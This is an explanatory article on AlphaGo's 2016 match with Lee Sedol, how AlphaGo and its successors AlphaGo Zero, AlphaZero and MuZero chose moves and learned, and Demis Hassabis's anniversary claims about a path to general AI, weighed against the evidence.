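# AlphaGo's tenth anniversary: what Demis Hassabis and Lee Sedol said, and how far the evidence bears them out

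## The 2016 match and the ideas needed to follow it

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built the program. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one in Seoul. On 10 March 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and now heads Google DeepMind, marked the anniversary with an essay, *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). He argues that the "creative spark" of a single move in the match, Move 37, set off breakthroughs that are now converging on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The essay includes a short statement from Lee, who calls AlphaGo's greatest lesson "a definitive preview of the AI era". Seven weeks later the two men met again at a Google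 event in Seoul, where Hassabis gave Lee a plaque of appreciation, according to The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026).

### Go and the limits of calculation

Go began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid of lines. A stone stays where it is placed unless the opponent captures it. A player captures a stone, or a connected group of stones, by filling every empty point next to it, and then removes it from the board. The aim is to control more of the board than the opponent, mostly by walling off empty areas, called territory.

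Lee and AlphaGo played under Chinese rules, which The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo* (2016) explained just before the match. A player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the empty points they enclose, and White gets 7.5 extra points for moving second. Koreans normally count territory and captured stones instead. A player who sees no way to catch up can resign, and every game of the match ended in resignation.

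Go has no hidden information and no element of chance, so a program could in principle follow every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and work backwards to the best one. Exact calculation has solved both noughts and crosses and checkers, but Go has far too many positions to check them all. Hassabis puts the number at 10^170, a 1 followed by 170 zeros, compared with an estimated 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A machine that had checked a billion billion positions every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36 of them.

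There are more possible games than positions, because many different sequences of moves lead to the same position. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) estimates that there are roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves, assuming a game of around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each.

Chess, like Go, is too large to calculate in full, but retellings of the AlphaGo story tend to leave this out. Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* (2026), for instance, describes IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as able to handle every theoretical combination of pieces. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, in fact looked a limited distance ahead and scored the positions it reached by rules its designers had written. Nobody managed to write scoring rules that worked well for Go. Counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who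 is ahead in chess, but in Go most stones stay on the board and their worth may depend on a fight that breaks out a hundred moves later. American Go E-Journal's report on the second game in Seoul, *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), named evaluating positions as the main roadblock for earlier programs.

### Learning, looking ahead and general intelligence

DeepMind got around the roadblock by using neural networks to learn to judge positions. A neural network is a program containing many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers little by little, using examples or trial and error, to improve the program's outputs. AlphaGo's policy network took in a board position and gave each legal move a probability of being worth considering. Its value network estimated who would win from a given position.

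The training began with supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce known correct answers, here the moves that strong human players had chosen in recorded games. It continued with reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in which behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. In Go, the natural reward is a win. To get enough games, DeepMind used self-play, in which the program played against versions of itself. During a game, AlphaGo also used tree search to explore possible moves and replies and compare where they led, and its networks narrowed down which lines to follow.

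AlphaGo could only play Go, and it contained no language model. A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict text. Google's Gemini models are of this type, and Hassabis says the latest of them use some of the techniques DeepMind developed for AlphaGo. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) was DeepMind's stated goal well before the match. In a closing post after the games, Google described AGI as a machine that could learn to perform the full range of human intellectual tasks, and added that "we're still a long way" from one.

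### The five games

Lee was 33 when the match began and had won 18 international titles. He knew AlphaGo mostly from its games in October 2015, when it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Lee thought those games showed a program still slightly weaker than himself. According to Youkyung Lee's Associated Press article *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (2016), Lee Sedol predicted on 22 February that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, but added that in a year or two the result would be hard to guess.

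By 8 March, the day before the first game, Lee was less sure. He had just heard Hassabis explain how AlphaGo worked, and he told reporters that he now thought it could "imitate human intuition a little bit". He still expected to win. In *8 years later* (2024), a piece for Google's blog, Lee admitted that when he received the invitation he had foreseen "an easy victory" and thought of the match as a casual experiment. His reading of the October games may have been fair, but AlphaGo had kept training for months since then, and nobody outside DeepMind could see the results, as the Go school Go Magic points out in *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*.

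Each side had two hours per game, followed by three 60-second overtime periods. Aja Huang, a DeepMind scientist, sat across from Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones on the board.

| Game | Date in March 2016 | Black | White | Winner | Moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 | AlphaGo | Lee | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 176 |
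| 4 | 13 | AlphaGo | Lee | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 280 |

In the first game AlphaGo started a fight early, after playing fairly calmly against Fan Hui. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a daily log of the match, describes the game as close throughout. According to Go Magic, later analysis with stronger programs puts AlphaGo comfortably ahead from very early on, so the people watching had probably misread the game. Lee resigned with almost half an hour left on his clock.

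#### Move 37

Hassabis's essay centres on a move from the second game. Lee, playing White, had just put a stone on the fourth line in from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo then played move 37, placing a black stone diagonally next to Lee's, on the fifth line. Players call this a shoulder hit, and they usually use it to press the opponent's stone towards the edge, where there is little room to make territory. A shoulder hit on the fifth line leaves the opponent much more room along the side, so AlphaGo seemed to be giving territory away.

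The professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, and some onlookers wondered whether Huang had put the stone on the wrong point. Lee was not at the board. Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East that Lee had gone out to the balcony to smoke, and that he looked "sort of amazed", and perhaps bemused, when he came back and saw the position. According to Dean, Lee then spent more than 12 minutes of his two hours on his reply.

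Google later put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The number came from the network DeepMind had trained to imitate strong human players, as Dean explains, so it measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was.

For a long time afterwards, nobody watching could say who was winning. Hassabis told reporters that AlphaGo's estimate had favoured it from about the middle of the game, while the professionals kept changing their minds. Lee resigned after 211 moves, more than ten points behind according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016). He said he was "speechless" and had never felt he was leading. In his 2026 essay, Hassabis calls the move decisive because, he says, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it about a hundred moves later.

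#### Move 78

Lee also lost the third game, and with it the match. He built a framework of stones and invited AlphaGo into it so that he could attack, but the attack petered out. His last attempt was a ko fight, a struggle over a point that the two sides can recapture in turn, and AlphaGo came out ahead. Afterwards Lee apologised for falling short of people's expectations. He said he had underestimated the program in the first game, missed chances in the second and felt too much pressure in the third.

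In the fourth game Lee took territory around the edges and let AlphaGo, playing Black, build a large sphere of influence. Go Magic estimates that AlphaGo led by roughly ten points when Lee played Move 78 on the 11-11 point, one diagonal step from the centre of the board. The stone landed in an area that had looked sealed, and it exposed several weaknesses in Black's position at once. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reported that Hassabis tweeted during the game that AlphaGo's mistake came in its reply, move 79. He told the BBC afterwards that AlphaGo had given Lee's move an extremely low probability, and Google's figure was again 1 in 10,000.

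AlphaGo then made a series of strange moves that only lost more points, and it resigned after move 180. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional (the top rank) commentating in English, called Move 78 "really brilliant", according to *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016), a report in the American Go E-Journal. By the next day he had gone through the variations and decided that the move should not have worked (Garlock, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, 2016), though it had worked against AlphaGo. Lee told reporters that he would not trade the win "for anything else in the world" (Fortune, *Striking Back Against the Machine*, 2016).

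Lee asked to play Black in the last game because he had won with White and thought a win with Black would be worth more. AlphaGo made an error in the bottom right corner that Redmond estimated at only about five points, and the game stayed close for hours. Lee resigned after 280 moves, when he was about two and a half points behind and only tiny gains remained. Google gave the prize of $1 million to charities and Go organisations.

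### How many people watched

Hassabis writes that over 200 million people watched the match, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page has the same figure. Neither gives a source or a counting method. The figure is hard to reconcile with the numbers Google released in 2016. In its closing post, Google reported 200 million page views for a hashtag about the match on Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network. The only viewer figure in the post is "tens of millions" watching live streams in China.

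A higher estimate appeared in the American Go E-Journal a month later. Power (2016), in *The Power Report*, cites Google for a cumulative live audience of 280 million over the five games, including YouTube, other internet streams and television in East Asia. If "cumulative" means that Google added the audiences of the five games together, someone who watched all five was counted five times. The number of different people could then be between about 56 million, if the same people watched every game, and 280 million. So 200 million individuals is possible, but it is safer to say that the match drew a live audience of at least tens of millions. Almost all of them were in East Asia or watching broadcasts from there. DeepMind's English-language YouTube channel peaked at just under 100,000 viewers during the first game.

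### What is in dispute

People disagree about four aspects of AlphaGo's place in history, though not about the score. The first is the creativity of Move 37. Lee and Hassabis both call the move creative, but Hassabis says it fell short of the kind of creativity he would want from an AGI. The second is how much AlphaGo contributed to DeepMind's later work. Hassabis traces that work back to the match, but Dean doubts that AlphaFold, the program for predicting protein shapes that won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize, inherited much from AlphaGo beyond part of its name. How much Gemini took from AlphaGo is also open to argument. The third is how opponents that Go players cannot beat have changed their game, which is a matter of evidence as well as taste. The fourth is what AGI forecasters should learn from the experts who, before the Fan Hui games, expected a victory over a human professional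 to be at least ten years off.

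## How AlphaGo chose its moves and how its successors learned

DeepMind published AlphaGo's design in *Nature* about six weeks before the match in Seoul. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described the version that had beaten Fan Hui the previous October. The version that beat Lee worked in much the same way. Between 2017 and 2019 DeepMind followed AlphaGo with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero, each of which did without something its predecessor had needed.

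### Training the policy network

DeepMind started with 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS Go Server, a website where people play Go. The players were strong, with ranks of 6 to 9 dan on the site, but most of what AlphaGo first learned did not come from champions. The researchers set aside a million positions for testing and showed the network the rest, along with rotated and mirrored copies. Each time, they adjusted the network to give a higher probability to the move the human had chosen. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly.

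The most accurate network picked the human's move in 57.0% of the test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other research group. It was too slow for AlphaGo to use in play, as it averaged its answers over eight orientations of the board and took 55 milliseconds per position. AlphaGo used a network that took about 5 milliseconds and scored 55.4%. The more accurate network won 69% of the games between the two when neither looked ahead, but only 5% when both used AlphaGo's search.

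The network's input also contained some human knowledge of Go. Besides the stones' positions, it included facts that DeepMind's code had worked out in advance, such as the number of empty points next to each group of stones and whether a ladder, a zigzag chase across the board, would end in a capture.

DeepMind then made a copy of the network and improved it by self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, since always facing the latest version could have taught it to beat only that one opponent. After each game, the training algorithm made the winner's moves slightly more probable and the loser's slightly less. In symbols, the change to the network's adjustable numbers, ρ, is proportional to

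z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

Here p(a|s) is the probability that the network assigns to move a in position s, and z is +1 if the player who made the move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The derivative gives the direction to change the numbers to make the move more probable, and a negative z reverses that direction. The rule gives a blunder in a won game the same credit as a brilliant move, but over many games good moves occur in wins more often than bad ones.

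This stage took a day and 1.28 million games. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one it had started from. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for every move. An earlier network that had only learned to imitate humans had won 11% against Pachi.

### Training the value network

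The value network learned from positions labelled with the eventual winner. DeepMind first trained it on every position from the human games, but it memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on positions from new games. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so a hundred of them add little more information than a few.

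The researchers therefore had the improved policy network play more than 30 million new games and took one position from each. The errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. Training took a week on 50 GPUs. Judging a position with the finished network was almost as accurate as playing it out many times with the improved policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

Hassabis writes in his anniversary essay that AlphaGo played "hundreds of thousands of games against itself". That figure is far too low for the published version, whose policy network played over a million games and whose value network needed 30 million more.

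### One cycle of the search

During a game, AlphaGo stored the sequences of moves it was considering as a tree. The root was the current position, and each branch was a move that led to a new position. Before playing each move, AlphaGo grew the tree by repeating a cycle of four steps many thousands of times.

In the first step, selection, the program starts at the root of the tree and follows the most promising move in each position, by a rule explained below, until it reaches the edge.

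In the second step, expansion, the program adds a position at the edge to the tree once the search has reached it often enough (the threshold started at 40 visits). The program then runs the policy network on that position once and stores the resulting move probabilities.

Next, the program evaluates the position it has reached in two ways. The value network scores it from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The program also plays the game out to the end with a much cruder policy, the rollout policy, and records who won. The rollout policy matched human moves only 24.2% of the time, but it took 2 millionths of a second to choose one, compared with about 3 thousandths for the policy network. AlphaGo gives the two evaluations equal weight.

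Finally, the program goes back along the path to the root, adding one visit to each move's count and updating that move's average evaluation with the result.

### The selection rule

At every position on the way down, AlphaGo selected the move with the highest value of Q + u, where

u = c · P · √N(parent) / (1 + N)

- Q is the average of all the evaluations that have come back through this move so far.
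- u is a bonus for moves that the search has not explored much.
- P is the probability that the policy network gave the move.
- N is the number of times the search has tried the move.
- N(parent) is the number of times the search has chosen any move from this position.
- c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. DeepMind set it to 5 for the games against Fan Hui.

At first the bonus favours moves with a high P. Each visit to a move increases its N and shrinks its bonus, so the search gradually relies more on Q and less on the policy network. An untried move keeps an N of 0, and its bonus slowly grows as visits to the other moves add up.

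An example shows how this leads the search to try an improbable move. Suppose the search has visited a position 9,999 times, so √N(parent) is almost exactly 100. Move A, with P = 0.30, has had all the visits, and move B, with P = 0.0001 (1 in 10,000), has had none.

| Move | P | N | Bonus u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.30 | 9,999 | 5 × 0.30 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.015 |
| B | 0.0001 | 0 | 5 × 0.0001 × 100 / 1 = 0.05 |

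If Q is 0 for both moves, B has the higher total, so the search tries it next. That visit halves B's bonus to 0.025. If the evaluation is +0.2, B's total becomes 0.225, far above A's, and B gets the next visits too. If the evaluation is −0.2, B's total drops to −0.175. With A's Q still at 0, the search would not return to B until the position had received about 650,000 visits.

The example depends heavily on A having a Q of 0. If both Qs had been 0 from the beginning, B would have had its first visit after about 3,000 visits to A. If A's Q had stayed at 0.1, a slight advantage, B's first visit would have come after about 46,000. A real position also has many other legal moves, most of which the search would try before B. So the rule lets a neglected move get a visit if the search runs for long enough, but AlphaGo will play the move only if its evaluation is good.

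When its search time ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest Q, which the search might have tried only a few times and overrated by chance. AlphaGo resigned if even its best move had an estimated chance of winning below 10%.

The P in the formula came from the network that imitated humans (the source of Google's 1-in-10,000 figure for Move 37), even though the self-play version was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo did better this way. They suggest this is because humans choose among varied promising moves, while self-play had trained the other network to focus on the single best one. The self-play network still influenced the search indirectly, because the value network had learned from its games.

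### How much each part contributed

DeepMind tested AlphaGo's parts by removing them and measuring the change in its Elo rating. On the Elo scale, a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. The complete single-machine version rated 2,890. It fell to 2,416 without the value network and to 2,177 without rollouts. The policy network, trained to imitate moves from human games, rated 1,517 without search. Search therefore added almost 1,400 points, so AlphaGo's strength did not come only from a learned feel for good moves.

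The single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. Against Fan Hui, DeepMind used a larger version that ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. It won the formal match 5–0, but Fan Hui won two of the five faster, informal games they also played that week.

The program that faced Lee five months later had larger networks and ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks. The most important change was that AlphaGo now played the value network's training games with its search switched on, instead of letting the policy network choose moves alone. DeepMind repeated the process several times, so each round of training used games played by a stronger program. The next version learned entirely in this way.

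### AlphaGo Zero and the end of human games

The table shows what DeepMind removed at each stage.

| Program | Trained on human games | Used design specific to Go | Rules given to the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | A little | Yes |
| AlphaZero | No | No | Yes |
| MuZero | No | No | Only the legal moves in the current position |

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. It also dropped the rollouts and the hand-coded information about ladders and empty points, and combined the policy and value networks into one. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a training loop in which the network learns from the search.

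In every position of a self-play game, the program runs a search of 1,600 cycles and records what share of the visits each move received. Call these shares π. At the end of the game it records the result, z. Training then adjusts the network, whose outputs are move probabilities p and an estimated result v, to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part measures the error in the network's prediction of the result. The second, a sum over all the moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's visit shares. A further small term keeps the network's adjustable numbers from growing too large. Since the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network would alone. The network improves by copying the search, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

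The first training run lasted three days and included 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee, which had taken months to train. After 72 hours, DeepMind played the two against each other under the time limits used in Seoul, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs in the match, while its opponent used 48. Training AlphaGo Zero took more hardware, including 64 GPUs to update the network.

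A second training run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could reach superhuman strength without human examples, but most of its 100–0 margin over the version that beat Lee probably came from better engineering. AlphaGo Master used the new network design and training method, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made inputs. Its Elo rating was 4,858, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, so more than three-quarters of the improvement between those two versions was possible with the human games still in. Silver and colleagues also found that switching to a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and that merging the two networks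 added around 600 more. One experiment supports the idea that human games had been holding AlphaGo back. DeepMind trained an identical network on human games, and it was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from people. It learned ladders only late in its training, though they are among the first things beginners are taught.

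### AlphaZero and one design for three games

AlphaGo Zero still relied on some features of Go. A Go position means the same thing when rotated or mirrored, so each one could provide eight training examples. AlphaZero did not use this method because it does not work in chess or shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, where pawns move only forward. AlphaZero also estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning, since chess games are often drawn, and it used nearly the same settings for all three games.

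Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full results in *Science* in December 2018, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They report training times of about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. AlphaZero needed 4 hours of training to outperform Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, and 30 hours to outperform the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee. An early version of the paper gave much shorter times for Go, 34 hours in total and 8 hours to outperform AlphaGo, and these figures still circulate.

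These times are short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the self-play games and 16 newer ones to train the network. Generating the chess games took nine hours, but would have taken about five years on a single TPU.

AlphaZero won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, a champion program, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), called AlphaGo Zero the strongest known Go player. However, AlphaZero played the version trained for three days, not the stronger one trained for 40.

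*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong. That seems fair if "general" refers to the method. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. Hassabis goes further in his essay, writing that AlphaZero taught itself to master any two-player game with no hidden information. DeepMind had tested it on three such games, and said in its 2018 announcement only that it could "potentially" master any of this kind.

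### The argument over the Stockfish match

DeepMind first reported its chess result in December 2017, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). AlphaZero played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. Critics thought Stockfish might have won under fair conditions. According to chess24's summary, they objected that Stockfish had too little memory (1 gigabyte) for storing positions it had already analysed, ran on an unusual number of processor cores, and had to spend exactly one minute on each move. A chess program normally manages its own clock, so it can save time on easy moves for difficult ones.

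DeepMind ran a new match between AlphaZero and Stockfish in early 2018, this time of 1,000 games. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 cores, as it had when it won the computer chess championship. According to ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, it also had 32 gigabytes of memory and tables of perfect play for positions with few pieces left. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

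AlphaZero was still ahead in 2018, but by less. Counting a draw as half a point, it scored about 57% of the available points, down from 64% in 2017. Its lead on the Elo scale fell from roughly 100 points to 50. The critics were right that the first match had exaggerated the gap, though any who expected the result to reverse were wrong.

DeepMind ran further matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book, a library of prepared first moves. AlphaZero won every match. Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* noted that the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games when AlphaZero had the black pieces. Some of those losses may have come from the way DeepMind varied AlphaZero's openings at random. It did this to avoid repeating whole games, because Stockfish always played the same moves from its book, and Silver and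 colleagues say it led to some losses.

The objection that AlphaZero had better hardware cannot be fully answered, because DeepMind designed it for TPUs, which Stockfish could not use, so the two programs could not compete on identical machines. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, but AlphaZero's large neural network needed far more arithmetic to evaluate each position. The best evidence that hardware did not decide the match is that AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. DeepMind published only 210 games from the main match, so outsiders could not check the rest.

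### MuZero and learning without being given the rules

AlphaZero's search needed the rules of the game to work out which moves were legal, what the board would look like after each move, and when the game was over. Those rules are easy to program for chess, but nobody can write down exact rules for most situations outside games. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules inside the search with a model that the program learned for itself.

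MuZero's network had three parts. The first converted the current position into a set of numbers, called a hidden state. The second used a hidden state and a possible move to predict the next hidden state and any reward the move would earn. The third used a hidden state to estimate move probabilities and the likely result, as AlphaZero's network did with a board position. MuZero could therefore look ahead by going from one hidden state to the next without working out the board position. Training only required the hidden states to lead to accurate predictions of the rewards, the result and the moves that the search would choose, so they did not have to describe the board.

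For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 TPUs to generate games and 16 to train the network. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, even though its network did less computation for each position in the search. It also played well with much longer searches than it had used in training. At Go it played about as well as AlphaZero when both had 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training.

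The claim in the paper's summary that MuZero did this without any knowledge of the game rules is a slight overstatement. The game software supplied the legal moves for the position on the board, though not for the future positions in MuZero's search, and identified the winner at the end. MuZero had to learn how the game would unfold between the current position and the result.

The same method worked on 57 Atari video games, where the input was the picture on the screen. MuZero's median score was about 20 times the human level, with random play counted as zero, and it beat the previous best program in 42 of the games. Looking ahead helped much less than in Go, and going beyond about 100 search cycles per move added little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect this was because the learned model was less accurate for Atari.

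MuZero still scored below the human testers in six of the 57 games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must get past a long series of obstacles before earning any points, it scored zero, while the human testers averaged 4,753. A program that learns by trial and error has nothing to learn from until it happens to earn a reward. This problem doesn't arise in Go, because every finished game has a winner.

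## Hassabis's view: Move 37 began a path to general AI

In his anniversary essay, Hassabis presents AlphaGo as the start of a line of research that could lead to AGI. He was chief executive of Google DeepMind when he wrote it. In August 2026 he handed over the daily running of the lab and became its chair, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to the staff memo that Gruber (2026) quotes.

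Hassabis makes four main claims in the essay, and a reader could accept some without the others. The first is that AlphaGo went beyond its human examples. The second is that its win showed the techniques were ready for science. The third is that DeepMind then used those techniques in later systems. The fourth is that AlphaGo's search and planning, combined with Gemini and specialised tools, will be critical for AGI.

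### Going beyond human examples

Hassabis cites Move 37 as evidence that AlphaGo, which began by imitating people, became more than a faster and steadier version of them. The network trained on human games had rated the move very improbable, so the search and the value network must have led AlphaGo to choose it.

Hassabis contrasts this with Deep Blue. In Abram's *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, a video interview from April 2026, he says Deep Blue's intelligence was in the minds of the grandmasters and programmers who wrote its rules. Deep Blue could not even play noughts and crosses. Nobody would have programmed Move 37 that way, because Go teachers tell pupils not to play on the fifth line so early in a game.

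AlphaGo could not play noughts and crosses either. AlphaZero weakens that objection because it learned three games with one method, though it used a separate network for each. It is also better evidence of originality than a single move, because it came up with chess strategies that Hassabis describes as new, even though people had been analysing the game with strong computers for decades.

### From the Go board to science

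Hassabis writes that he knew "the moment we won the match in Seoul" that the technology was ready for science. He reasons that Go and many scientific problems both have far too many possibilities to check them all, but a program that has learned which ones look promising can find a good answer by searching a small fraction of them.

He gave Abram the example of drug discovery. One AI system proposes a compound, and another predicts how strongly it will bind to the drug's target protein. Further predictions show whether the compound would also bind to any of the roughly 20,000 other proteins in the human body, which could cause side effects. The system then alters the compound and tries again. Chemists test only the final candidates in the laboratory, so they can consider thousands of times more compounds than they could by experiment alone.

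Hassabis had the idea of using AI for science well before the match. As a Cambridge student in the 1990s, he heard about the problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks, known as the protein folding problem, and thought AI might solve it one day. Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation, opens with the point that his ultimate goal was always scientific. His second claim is therefore mostly about timing and confidence. Winning at Go could have convinced him that it was time to start on proteins, even if AlphaFold ended up using little of AlphaGo's design.

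### The systems on Hassabis's list

The third claim is about what DeepMind built afterwards. The table gives Hassabis's main examples and the connection he draws in each case.

| System | Achievement | Connection to AlphaGo, according to Hassabis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicted the shapes of all 200 million proteins known to science | AlphaGo had shown that AI could handle a vast number of possibilities |
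| AlphaProof | With another system, AlphaGeometry 2, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Combines language models with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search |
| Gemini Deep Think | Reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad | Used an approach "inspired by AlphaGo" |
| AlphaEvolve | Found a new way to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers on which neural networks run | Explores computer code as AlphaGo explored moves |
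| AI co-scientist | Arrived at a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing | Uses AlphaGo's principles of search and reasoning, with AI agents debating ideas |

Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. He names no component that AlphaFold took from AlphaGo, but he writes that DeepMind went on to apply AlphaGo's approach to "many other areas", which implies that AlphaFold used it too.

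Some of the other connections are closer to analogies. Many programs, some much older than AlphaGo, search through possible answers. Hassabis told Abram that AlphaEvolve combines Gemini with genetic algorithms, a decades-old technique of repeatedly varying candidate solutions and keeping the better ones.

Hassabis's colleagues Thore Graepel, who worked on AlphaGo, and Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific research, told a similar story in an anniversary episode of the lab's podcast. Graepel put the lesson of the match as a question: "If we can do this, then what else could we do?" Kohli said AlphaGo had made it clear that AI was already passing human-level intelligence, though only "in particular areas".

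According to a summary by Podsumo (2026), the episode also covered the critical role of verifiers, which check whether a proposed answer is right. The third claim depends on having such checks. The rules of Go settle who has won, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so AlphaGo and AlphaProof could learn from millions of reliable results. A new hypothesis in biology may take months of laboratory work to test, which leaves a program with much less to learn from.

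### Three ingredients for AGI

Hassabis proposes building AGI by combining Gemini's model of the world, AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialised tools. DeepMind designed Gemini to handle audio, video, images and code as well as text, so that it could learn how the world works and not only how people write about it. The tools could include AlphaFold, which a general system could use when it needed the structure of a protein.

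Gemini and AlphaGo-style search fit together fairly well. A system planning work in a laboratory or on a power grid would lack exact rules like those AlphaGo used in its search, so it would need a model to predict the results of its actions. Gemini could provide that model, and the system could then use search to compare several plans before acting on one.

MuZero, which planned with a model it had learned, is a small-scale precedent, although Hassabis doesn't mention it in the essay. Its results also give reason for caution, because planning helped it much less in Atari games than in Go. A model of the whole world could also be wrong in many more ways than a model of a video game.

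A month after the essay, Hassabis told Abram that the problem of bringing AlphaGo's ideas into general models like Gemini "still hasn't fully been cracked". He does not say which of AlphaGo's techniques the latest Gemini models use.

The essay leaves out two other contributors to Gemini, the transformer and scale. The transformer is the neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that modern language models use. Hassabis told Abram that DeepMind had thought language might need one, two or three more breakthroughs, but that transformers with some reinforcement learning on top turned out to be enough. Scale means larger models trained with more computing power. In an interview with the investor Harry Stebbings, transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis said the returns from scaling were "still very substantial", though a bit smaller than at the start.

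These omissions do little harm to the recipe, which already includes both through Gemini, itself a very large transformer. They do more harm to the essay as history, because a good part of the path to Gemini began somewhere other than Move 37.

### Inventing a game as deep as Go

Hassabis calls Move 37 only "a glimpse" of AI's potential to think outside the box. He writes that true invention would mean creating a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go, and that an AGI would need to be able to do that.

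This reads as an illustration in the English essay, but the Vietnamese edition, which Google published on its local blog, explicitly presents it as a test of whether a model has the ability. The Vietnamese text also makes a stronger claim about AGI, describing it as on the threshold of becoming real, where the English has "on the horizon". A translator may have chosen the words, but the idea of a test fits what Hassabis says elsewhere. He told Fast Company Middle East that the game should take five minutes to learn, a few hours to play and several lifetimes to master, and that it should be beautiful. He added that the systems of April 2026 were "nowhere near that".

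Hassabis makes the same distinction in science. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, in a discussion transcribed by Versolexis, he said that coming up with a question or a theory is much harder than solving an existing problem. He thought AI would eventually manage it, but said there might still be "one or two missing ingredients".

Inventing a game differs from playing one because the inventor has to decide the rules and the goal, which people had already fixed for AlphaGo. But it would be hard to judge whether a system had invented a game as good as Go. Programs could play the new game against each other to measure how long it lasts and how many levels of skill separate a beginner from an expert, but this would not show that people would still find it beautiful after a lifetime of study. Almost no one has invented a game as good as Go, so a system that failed the test might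 still be as creative as most people. Hassabis could reply that an AGI with the full range of human abilities has to match the best inventors, not typical ones.

### What Hassabis says about risk elsewhere

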